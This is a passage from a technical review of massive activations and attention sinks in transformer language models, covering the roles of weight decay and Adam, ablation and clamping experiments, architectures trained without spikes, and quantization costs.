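| Learning rate never lowered | 2,870 | 10.7 |
| β₂ of 0.9 instead of 0.95 | 2,832 | 10.1 |
| β₂ of 0.999 instead of 0.95 | 1,855 | 10.7 |
| Twice as many training tokens | 1,848 | 9.5 |

Removing weight decay had the largest effect, more than tripling the spike. Without weight decay, the alignment theorem gives no reason to expect the gate and up rows to line up, so longer rows or larger down weights are more likely to have caused the increase. The table doesn't show how much the spike varies between runs with the same settings, so the smaller differences are hard to interpret.

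McClendon and colleagues resumed training their 51-million-parameter model from a checkpoint near the peak of the massive activation, with and without weight decay. The median magnitude of the activations kept rising without weight decay, but with it the median fell by 11 percent at a constant learning rate and by 18 percent when the learning rate also declined.

They also trained models with four strengths of weight decay λ, from 0.05 to 0.4. With stronger decay, the massive activation peaked earlier and at a lower value. The peak value was roughly proportional to λ^(−1/2), so quadrupling λ roughly halves it.

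A simple balance produces this relationship. Let m be the size of the massive activation, and assume that it is proportional to the length of the weights that write to its channel. If the optimizer's push weakens as c/m while weight decay pulls back in proportion to m, then, with time measured in suitable units,

dm/dt = c/m − λ · m

Growth stops at m = √(c/λ), which is the λ^(−1/2) law. Without weight decay, m grows as √(2ct) and never peaks.

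McClendon and colleagues chose the form c/m to match the measured peaks, so the peaks aren't an independent test of it. The writing weights did grow with the square root of time before the peak, which is a better check. The 7-billion-parameter result also fits. Without weight decay, the balance sets no upper limit, so 12,275 may be the size the spike had reached when training stopped.

The balance doesn't explain the decline after the peak. At λ = 0.1, the length of the writing weights kept rising, from 10.8 to 11.5, while the activation per unit of weight length fell from 4.2 to 3.2. McClendon and colleagues did not find out why.

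Weight decay, which penalises squared weights, could also help explain why so few units are strong. Suppose one unit has aligned gate and up rows of length 2 and a down weight of 2. Its eigenvalue is 2 · 2 · 2 = 8, and its squared weights sum to 12. Eight units with aligned rows of length 1 and down weights of 1 could together supply the same eigenvalue, but their squared weights would sum to 24. The penalty is therefore smaller for one strong unit than for several weaker ones with the same combined effect.

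The same argument doesn't explain why the unit writes to few channels. One down weight of 2 and four down weights of 1 have the same sum of squares, and they add vectors of the same length to the residual stream. So neither the gradient explanation nor a squared penalty favours a spike in one channel over a vector of the same length spread across many. Anything that favours the spike must treat individual channels differently from mixtures of channels.

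### Why the growth falls on single channels

The transformer architecture gives little reason to expect single channels to be special. Rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's function unchanged, apart from the effect of the learned scales in the normalization. Yet channels in trained models behave differently from random directions. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) provisionally attributed this to Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives. They ruled out layer normalization and the limited precision of computer arithmetic as causes.

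Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. It then moves the weight by roughly

learning rate · (average gradient) / √(average squared gradient)

This scaling depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose the first gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Plain gradient descent, usually called SGD, moves the weights along (3, 4). Adam divides each entry by its own size, so it moves the weights along (1, 1). In rotated coordinates where the same gradient is (5, 0), Adam moves the weights along the gradient. The forum post *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* describes the general case, in which rotating a network's parameters before training and undoing the rotation afterward changes the model Adam produces but not the one SGD produces.

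Adam can also make a channel keep growing when its gradients are tiny, as long as they consistently point the same way. A constant gradient of 0.001 produces a full-size step, while one that alternates between 1 and −1 produces almost no step because it averages out.

This explains why individual channels can be special under Adam, but not why only a few become large. The step along (1, 1) shows that Adam evens out growth between weights with consistent gradients. Raising four down weights to 1 takes half as many full-size steps as raising one to 2, so Adam would reach the four-weight version sooner. For there to be only a few spike channels, either few channels must have consistent gradients or most large channels must later shrink.

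In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested Adam's role by training models with a variant called OrthoAdam. It applies a fixed random rotation to each gradient, uses Adam's scaling, and then reverses the rotation, so the scaling no longer acts on the model's own coordinates. They also tried softmax-1, a modified softmax that adds 1 to the denominator so that a head's attention weights can add up to less than 1. With softmax-1, the first token almost never received the most attention.

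The table shows the largest activation in two models with 130 million parameters, averaged over layers.

| Model | Training | First token | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design | Standard | 7,018 | 1,015 |
| GPT-2 design | softmax-1 | 1,134 | 968 |
| GPT-2 design | OrthoAdam | 4,285 | 433 |
| GPT-2 design | Both | 318 | 262 |
| Llama 2 design | Standard | 4,623 | 1,627 |
| Llama 2 design | softmax-1 | 1,340 | 1,230 |
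| Llama 2 design | OrthoAdam | 4,686 | 1,629 |
| Llama 2 design | Both | 161 | 157 |

OrthoAdam alone lowered the first token's largest value by 39 percent in the GPT-2 design and had no effect in the Llama 2 design. Softmax-1 alone lowered it by 84 percent in the GPT-2 design and 71 percent in the Llama 2 design, which fits the idea that attention sinks push training toward large values on the first token. Only using both methods together brought the first token's largest value close to those of the other tokens. In the GPT-2 design, OrthoAdam had a larger relative effect on the other tokens, whose large values are more like outlier features than massive activations.

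Kaul and colleagues identify adaptive optimizers such as Adam as the main cause of large activations. They base this partly on shorter runs with the 130-million-parameter GPT-2 design, in which the largest value was 432 with Adam and 302 with RMSProp, a related optimizer. The largest value was 18 with SGD and momentum, which averages gradients over time but doesn't rescale each weight's step.

The SGD model trained eight times as long as the Adam model and reached a lower perplexity (25.3 versus 26.6), so its small activations weren't simply a sign of poor training. But all the runs used softmax-1, so they don't show whether SGD would prevent first-token spikes in an ordinary transformer.

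The learned scales in the normalization also matter. The models in the table use a single scale for all channels. In the shorter runs with softmax-1 and OrthoAdam, the largest value was 44 with a single scale but 737 when RMSNorm had one scale per channel, as it does in Llama. With Adam, it was 432 with a single scale and 629 with per-channel scales. So either Adam or per-channel scales seems enough to produce large values in single channels. This is compatible with Elhage and colleagues' finding, because layer normalization can be unnecessary when Adam already singles out individual channels.

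The largest model that Kaul and colleagues trained shows that a vector can be long without spikes. With softmax-1 and OrthoAdam, the first token in this 1.4-billion-parameter GPT-2 model had an average largest value of 182 and a kurtosis of 3.1, almost exactly the value for a Gaussian distribution. The largest of a few thousand Gaussian numbers is about 3.5 times their root mean square, so this vector's root mean square was probably around 50, similar to that of the first token in Llama 2 7B. The vector's length was spread over all channels, and the model's perplexity was about the same as with standard training.

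*S2D* (2026), which proposes a way to limit outliers, also attributes their size largely to the optimizer. It cites research in which less adaptive versions of Adam produced fewer outliers. The results from Kaul and colleagues support a narrower conclusion for the first token, because changing only the optimizer left most of the spike in place.

### Which channels become large

If the architecture determined the spike channels, they should be the same in every training run. McClendon and colleagues compared runs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights among other things. The table lists the three channels with the largest activations on the sink token, in numerical order.

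| Model | Run | Top three channels |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | Default | 130, 357, 966 |
| Pythia 410M | Seed 1 | 27, 110, 345 |
| Pythia 410M | Seed 2 | 216, 424, 584 |
| 51-million-parameter model | Seed 1337 | 207, 308, 399 |
| 51-million-parameter model | Seed 2024 | 114, 263, 399 |

The three Pythia runs have no top-three channel in common. With 1,024 channels, random selection would give this result about 97 percent of the time. The two smaller models share channel 399. An overlap like this would happen by chance about 2 percent of the time, but a single coincidence is weak evidence that some channels are favoured. The layer where the massive activations first appear and the position of the sink token also varied between seeds. The architecture therefore doesn't seem to reserve particular channels, although the number of sink channels was always between one and three.

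The largest channels emerge early in training. In Pythia 410M, the top three were set by about step 4,000 of 143,000 and did not change afterward. In the 51-million-parameter model, the largest channel changed from 221 to 308 and then to 207 before settling by about step 5,000.

### Why only a few channels stay large

In Pythia 410M, the top three channels held 55 percent of the first token's squared length at step 16,000 and 99 percent at the end of training. Over the same period, their size relative to the typical size of the other channels grew about ninefold.

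Much of this change came from the other channels shrinking. The top three rose and then declined slightly, while mid-ranked channels shrank at different times. The top three gained about 2.9 times as much as the others lost, and the vector's overall size also rose and fell, so the channels weren't simply dividing up a fixed total.

McClendon and colleagues sorted the channels by size and tracked the largest ratio between neighbours, which measures the gap between the leading channels and the rest. In Pythia 410M, this ratio rose from near 1 to about 17 by the end of training. The ratio of the largest channel to the median had mostly settled by step 10,000. A channel can therefore become very large well before a clear gap separates the few largest from the rest.

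An earlier result from Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues describes only the ratio to the median. They fitted the ratio's course through training with

ratio(t) = A · e^(−κx) · log x + K, with x = τt + t₀

Here t is the training step, and A, κ, K, τ and t₀ are fitted separately for each layer. The logarithm makes the curve rise quickly at first, and the exponential makes it decline later. The peak is where x · log x = 1/κ. The curve fits 188 layers of the Pythia models with an average R² of 0.984 (1 would be a perfect fit). The parameters can be predicted from features of the architecture, so the design may influence when and how strongly spikes form, even though it doesn't determine which channels carry them.

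A close fit with five adjustable parameters isn't an explanation. The ratio of the massive activation to the median can also rise while the massive activation shrinks, if the median shrinks faster. This happened in one layer of the 51-million-parameter model, where the ratio rose throughout training to about 400 even though the massive activation peaked near step 20,000.

Adam's scaling helps to explain how channels stay large against weight decay. McClendon and colleagues took all the weights w that write to a channel, with gradient g_w, and calculated

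G = −(w · g_w) / ‖w‖²

G measures how fast the loss pushes these weights to grow, so the channel should grow if G exceeds the weight decay λ. In Pythia 410M, λ is 0.01, and G computed from the raw gradients was about 0.0001, even for the large channels. After Adam-style scaling, G exceeded 0.01 for the large channels but stayed near zero for random ones. Adam therefore seems to sustain the large channels by amplifying small, persistent gradients. The calculation approximates Adam's scaling with new gradients from WikiText-2, so it doesn't reproduce the original training steps exactly.

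However, G doesn't predict which large channels stay large. The G values of the ten channels that were largest at the end overlapped with those of the large channels that later shrank by more than 80 percent.

McClendon and colleagues tested other possible explanations without success:

- Shrinking channels might lose the gradients that sustain them, but their gradients remained comparable to those of the survivors.
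- The number of survivors might depend on how much attention the sink needs, but across seeds of the 70- and 160-million-parameter models the two were uncorrelated.
- A fixed total size might force channels to compete, but the total wasn't fixed.

The cause of the small number of spike channels is therefore unknown, although the way they emerge during training has been described. Many channels grow at first, a few become the largest early on, and most of the others shrink over the rest of training. This sequence is well documented only in Pythia. The 51-million-parameter model was trained for much less time, and its top eight channels all kept between 78 and 89 percent of their peak size, with no clear gap between a few dominant channels and the rest.

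Pythia's feed-forward blocks have no gate, so they lack the quadratic forms of a SwiGLU block. McClendon and colleagues measured the sizes of activations and weights, not quadratic gain. A SwiGLU model might start with only a few high-gain channels, or it might start with many and lose most of them. Researchers could find out by computing the leading eigenvalue of S_k for every channel at successive checkpoints of a SwiGLU model. Repeating this on a model trained without weight decay would show whether decay removes the weaker channels or only limits the growth of the strongest.

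## What do massive activations do for the model, and can it do without them?

Removing massive activations from a trained model can destroy its performance, but models trained with a different normalization or with gated attention predict text just as well with far smaller activations. Both results make sense because RMSNorm turns a spike token into a nearly constant vector, which the attention blocks use but a model can replace.

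### What RMSNorm does to a spike token

RMSNorm comes before each attention block and limits every channel in Llama 2 7B to a magnitude of 64 before the learned scales apply, so no attention block receives a value of 2,622. The table shows the results of applying the formula to the four massive activations that Sun, Chen and colleagues recorded in this model. The calculation leaves out the learned scales and assumes that the values belong in pairs to the first token and the full stop, as their ratios suggest.

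| Channel | First token, before | First token, after | Full stop, before | Full stop, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger spike channel | 2,622 | 55.1 | 802 | 55.0 |
| Smaller spike channel | 1,547 | 32.5 | 477 | 32.7 |
| Typical other channel | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.2 | 0.014 |

The normalized vectors are bounded and sparse, with almost all of their length in two channels. They are also nearly identical, although one token's spike was three times as tall as the other's before normalization. The other information about each token is still in the residual stream, but normalization shrinks it to 0.004 or 0.014 per channel, so it hardly affects the next block.

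Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured this collapse in Llama 2 7B. The vectors of different spike tokens point in varied directions before the step-up block, but their cosine similarities are close to 1 after it. Shi and colleagues found that the first token's direction in Qwen3-4B also barely changes between tasks or between layers once the massive activations have emerged.

Above a certain height, making a spike taller has almost no effect. Doubling both spikes on the first token would leave 55.1 and 32.5 unchanged and only reduce 0.004 to 0.002. So it is unsurprising that training without weight decay more than tripled the largest activation without producing more sinks. The share of heads with a sink fell from 46 to 34 percent.

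### From a constant vector to an attention sink

Each attention head multiplies the normalized vector by its key matrix. Let a and b be the columns of that matrix that belong to the two spike channels. Up to signs, the first token's key is then

k ≈ 55.1 · a + 32.5 · b

A key in Llama 2 7B has 128 dimensions, but the keys of all spike tokens lie close to the plane that contains a and b. Because the ratio between the spike channels hardly changes, they even lie close to a single point in that plane. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that such keys typically occupy only one or two dimensions. (Rotary position encoding, which Llama models use, then turns each key by an angle that depends on its position. Strictly, only the first token's key stays the same in every text.)

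A head can learn to produce queries that score high against this fixed key whatever the text contains. Suppose 99 other tokens all have the same score and the first token's score is 5 higher. Softmax gives the first token e⁵ / (e⁵ + 99), or 60 percent of the weight. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that scores between ordinary tokens are mostly negative, while scores against spike tokens are slightly positive.

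Not every head behaves this way. Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose that a head has a sink if its queries lie closer to the spike tokens' key than to ordinary keys. They illustrate this with t-SNE, a plotting method, using one head of each kind. t-SNE can distort distances, so the proposal still needs to be tested by measuring the distances directly across many heads.

A sink is useful because softmax weights have to add up to 1. When no token is relevant to a head, the head must still put its weight somewhere, and a token with a constant value vector is a harmless place for it. Sun, Chen and colleagues split the attention output in Llama 2 7B into the part from spike tokens and the part from all other tokens. The part from spike tokens was nearly the same at every position, so it works like a bias term, a constant that a layer adds regardless of its input. Sun, Canziani and colleagues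 add that heads with sinks mostly attend to nearby tokens. The sink may let these heads ignore distant text.

Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, tested what causes attention sinks by training models with about a million parameters to look up an answer in a text. The first token received 31.6 percent of the attention when the loss covered every next-token prediction as well as the answer, and 4.9 percent when it covered only the answer. The models found the answer about equally often in both cases. This fits the idea that sinks arise because heads must produce an output even at positions where they have little to contribute. The 31.6 percent figure is uncertain because the three runs behind it ranged from 9 to 46 percent.

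### Does a constant vector need only a few channels?

A sink requires a long vector with a fixed direction, but that direction could involve every channel. If the first token's vector had the same length but was spread evenly over all 4,096 channels, always with the same pattern of signs, it would contain no massive activations. Its key would still be a fixed combination of the key matrix's columns, and therefore the same for every input.

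Sparsity keeps the keys in a few dimensions even if the ratios between the spike channels vary, but this adds little because the ratios hardly vary.

Keeping spikes in single channels may have an advantage. Each layer's RMSNorm has a separate learned scale for every channel, so a layer can strengthen or weaken its response to a spike by changing one or two scales. If the spike were spread over all channels, the same adjustment would also rescale the information about ordinary tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues point to a related case in Llama 2 13B, where earlier research had found an outlier normalization scale whose removal severely damages the model. That scale belongs to channel 2100, one of the two spike channels. Kaul and colleagues' finding that per-channel scales produced much larger values than a single scale is also consistent with this explanation. Neither result establishes that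 this is why spikes occur in only a few channels.

A model may make the first token's vector long because a constant vector is useful, but that doesn't explain why it concentrates the length in two channels instead of spreading it across thousands.

### Removing massive activations from trained models

In 2024, Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appear. In Llama 2 7B, perplexity on WikiText rose from 5.47 to infinity, and average accuracy on five tasks fell from 68.95 to 36.75 percent. Setting the same number of ordinary values to zero had no effect. Replacing the massive activations with their averages over 100 texts left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94 percent. The model's performance therefore depends on these values, but not on their small variations from text to text. The results followed the same pattern in Llama 2 13B.

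In 2025, Owen and colleagues repeated both interventions on many more models. Replacing the values with their averages was harmless in almost every model. Setting them to zero had very different effects on WikiText perplexity.

| Model | Original | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 |
| OLMo 7B (July 2024) | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 172 |
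| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| OPT 6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would break when their massive activations were removed. They noticed only a weak tendency for the damage to be greater in models where these values rise quickly, stay level and fall quickly. The method itself may produce this tendency, because it removes the values only once, and a model that adds to them in several layers can build them up again. OPT and Falcon 2 11B both add to them in several layers, and both were barely affected, so their results don't show that they could do without massive activations altogether.

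In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (July 2026), Li ran a stricter test that removed the values in every layer by holding the three largest spike channels at zero or at their median. The table gives the loss and the average attention on the first token, measured on eight texts of 128 tokens.

| Model | Attention, original | Attention, clamped | Loss, original | Loss, clamped |
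|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.675 | 0.049 | 3.2 | 14.1 |
| GPT-2 | 0.547 | 0.550 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.640 | 0.713 | 3.4 | 9.2 |

Clamping three random channels instead raised the loss by at most 0.18. In Llama 3 8B, the sink almost vanished, judged against the roughly 0.042 that the first token would receive if attention were spread evenly. The attention that tokens paid to themselves and to their immediate predecessors hardly changed, so the freed attention spread widely over the text. The loss of 14.1 is worse than the 11.8 that guessing uniformly from the vocabulary would give.

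Li also measured how much a difference between tokens can grow if the same attention pattern is applied repeatedly. This measure rose from 1.4 to 7.4 in Llama 3 8B when the sink disappeared, so sinks may also limit this growth.

In GPT-2 and Pythia, the sink survived although the loss rose sharply. Li attributes the contrast with Llama to architecture, because Llama uses RMSNorm and full rotary position encoding while GPT-2 and Pythia use layer normalization. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only three models, and Llama 3 8B is also far larger than the other two and has a different feed-forward design. The Pythia result is striking because McClendon and colleagues found that the same three channels hold 99 percent of the first token's squared length at the end of training. Without them, normalization would enlarge the remaining channels about tenfold, which may be enough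 for attention to pick out the first token.

The damage in GPT-2 is hard to interpret because when Owen and colleagues set its massive activations to zero in one layer, perplexity rose only from 30.42 to 30.57. Either GPT-2 rebuilds the values after a single removal, or the clamping did its harm at other tokens, since it overwrote the three channels on every token, not just the first. Clamping only the first token in every layer would distinguish these explanations.

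Llama 3.2 1B kept about half of its attention sink when Mao and colleagues removed its massive activations through the gating channel, so in at least this Llama model the sink does not depend entirely on them.

Weakening the constant vector can even improve accuracy slightly. Shi and colleagues zeroed channels of the first token's attention input in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, from the emergence layer onward, starting with the channels that have the largest learned scales. Zeroing 10 percent of the channels raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 64.4 to 64.9 percent. Zeroing all of them lowered it to 37.9 percent, but the model reached 62.2 percent when fine-tuned with all of them zeroed.

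That recovery suggests that the model can adapt to softmax-1, which Kaul and colleagues used. If the key and value projections have no bias terms, an input of zeros gives a key and a value of zero. The first token then adds e⁰ = 1 to the softmax denominator and nothing to the output, exactly as softmax-1 does. A short period of training with this substitute brought the model to within about two points of its original performance.

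### Models trained without large spikes

Damaging a trained model shows what that model depends on. Testing whether a model needs massive activations at all requires training it under conditions that discourage them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues did this with their 7-billion-parameter model and measured the share of heads with a sink on 64-token texts, using the usual threshold of 0.3.

| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
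|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-norm) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, query-key variant | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention gate for each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Attention gate for each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One attention gate per token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Fixed gate for each channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
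| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Loss only on positions 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |

Sandwich normalization adds a second RMSNorm after each block. A block can then add at most 64 to any channel before the learned scales apply, so a spike of 520 requires either several blocks or large scales. Sinks remained almost as common as before. But the added normalization doesn't guarantee small spikes. Owen and colleagues note that Gemma 3 also normalizes before and after its blocks, and the normalization at the output produces its values beyond the float16 limit.

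The query-key variant normalizes the input only for queries and keys. Its largest activation was 92, below the usual threshold for a massive activation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues infer that spikes exist mainly to influence queries and keys. The inference is loose because this variant leaves the values unnormalized. A spike would pass into them at full size, and training may have avoided spikes for that reason.

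DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a function that squashes each channel separately. Very large inputs all give nearly the same output, and a large value in one channel no longer shrinks the others, so a spike can't create a sparse, constant vector that way. Yet the model using it had the most attention sinks of all. It still used the first token as a fixed reference point, but nobody has identified how.

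Owen and colleagues independently obtained a similar result in a 1-billion-parameter Llama-style model. DynamicTanh cut the largest activation from 1,416 to 47, but attention remained concentrated. Average task accuracy fell from 50.3 to 49.9 percent, and adding a method that keeps the weights' variance near a target brought it back to 50.3 percent.

Gating instead multiplies the attention output by numbers computed from the current token, so a head can bring its output close to zero without a sink. Both sinks and spikes nearly disappeared when each head or channel had its own gate. Fixed gates, which don't depend on the text, left the sinks in place. When all heads shared one gate per token, the largest activation fell by more than 90 percent, but the sinks fell by only a third.

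Gating had similar effects in a model with 15 billion parameters. According to Rizwan and colleagues, in the 2025 study that introduced the method, gating cut attention to the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 percent and the largest activation from about 1,053 to 94. Sharing the gate across heads reduced the activations but left 30.1 percent of attention on the first token. In the million-parameter models that Rizwan and colleagues trained, the effect on sinks was too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. The gates in these models were still mostly open after 1,500 training steps, averaging 0.69 compared with 0.12 in the large model.

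Another approach gives each attention head a learned key and value that don't belong to any token. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-2 trained this way reached the same loss without massive activations. Owen and colleagues also got smaller activations in GPT-2, but the model did worse on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. In their Llama-style model, the method didn't remove the massive activations, the largest of which was 1,512.

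### What separates spikes from sinks

Sinks can exist without large spikes, since the models with the query-key variant and DynamicTanh have many sinks. The last two rows of the table, where the loss leaves out early positions, suggest that large spikes can also exist with few sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help the model predict from short contexts.

The evidence for this half of the separation is weaker, because the 64-token test texts contain only positions that the training loss excluded. Measuring the sink ratio at positions that the loss included would settle the question.

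Some changes also affect both sinks and spikes. Shrinking each attention head from 128 dimensions to 8 reduced the share of heads with a sink to 4.1 percent and the largest activation to 291, though it also raised perplexity to 11.3. Small heads may have too few dimensions to keep the sink's key separate from ordinary keys. The best reading is that sinks depend on what the heads need to do, and that spikes are how a pre-norm model usually produces the constant key for sinks.

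### Indispensable bias or by-product?

Sun, Chen and colleagues describe massive activations as "indispensable bias terms", while Sun, Canziani and colleagues regard them as an artifact of the pre-norm design. These claims are compatible because the first is about what the activations do in the model and the second is about why they arise.

The zeroing and clamping experiments show that models such as Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B can't work without massive activations once training has built the rest of the network around them. But when models were trained from scratch, several designs with largest activations between 92 and 520 predicted text as well as the baseline or better, so a 7-billion-parameter model doesn't need values in the thousands to reach the baseline's perplexity.

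Pre-norm makes large spikes possible and useful, but calling them a by-product of pre-norm goes somewhat too far. The models with attention gates kept the pre-norm design and still lost about 95 percent of the spike, so the lack of another way to silence a head seems to be part of the cause. The experiments with V-scale showed that the gradients that collect on the first token also contribute.

Vemula tested a third explanation in June 2026. The residual stream has to serve both as working space and as the place that holds the final answer, and massive activations might be a response to this conflict. Vemula gave each token two streams. Blocks could write to and erase from a scratch stream D, while an answer stream C could only accumulate:

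C ← C + c · P(D)

Here c is a gate between 0 and 1, and P is a learned map that starts as the identity. By the end of training, the model made its predictions from C alone.

The outlier was smaller than in a standard model but did not disappear. In the models with 290 million parameters, the largest channel's average magnitude in the answer stream was 7.0 times the median, compared with 28.3 times in a standard model. That channel was still 3.4 times as large on the first token as on tokens overall, and a stronger penalty on adding to the answer stream raised this ratio to 4.7. Vemula concludes that massive activations serve a function and that the model rebuilds them wherever it reads its answer.

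The design gives a simpler explanation for much of this. The answer stream is a sum of mapped copies of the scratch stream, and channel 22 dominates both, so an outlier in the scratch stream would carry over even if it were useless for the answer. The scratch stream's ratio of 17.8 is more informative, because that stream still had a prominent outlier even though it no longer had to preserve the answer. This counts against the idea that the double role causes the problem.

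The experiment doesn't test the pre-norm explanation, because every block still normalized its input and used ordinary softmax attention. It also trained each design only once, and the standard model's outlier was no larger on the first token than on other tokens.

### The cost in low-precision arithmetic

The main practical reason to avoid massive activations is that they increase rounding error in low-precision arithmetic. An 8-bit integer format has 127 steps on each side of zero. If all the values in a hidden state share a range that reaches 2,622, each step is about 21, and an ordinary value of 0.2 becomes zero. The inputs to the attention matrices are less extreme because RMSNorm has already rescaled them, but a range that reaches 55 still has steps of 0.43, so a typical value near 1 is only two steps from zero. Giving each token its own range protects the ordinary tokens. Another remedy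 rotates the channels before rounding, which would spread the first token's two spikes over all 4,096 channels with none above about 65. Vemula found no difference between designs when storing weights in 8 or 4 bits, but that test didn't round the activations, where the spikes occur. Li recommends special care with the spike channels when compressing Llama-type models and considers models with layer normalization less fragile. The clamping results give little support for taking less care with those models, since overwriting the spike channels more than doubled the loss in both GPT-2 and Pythia.
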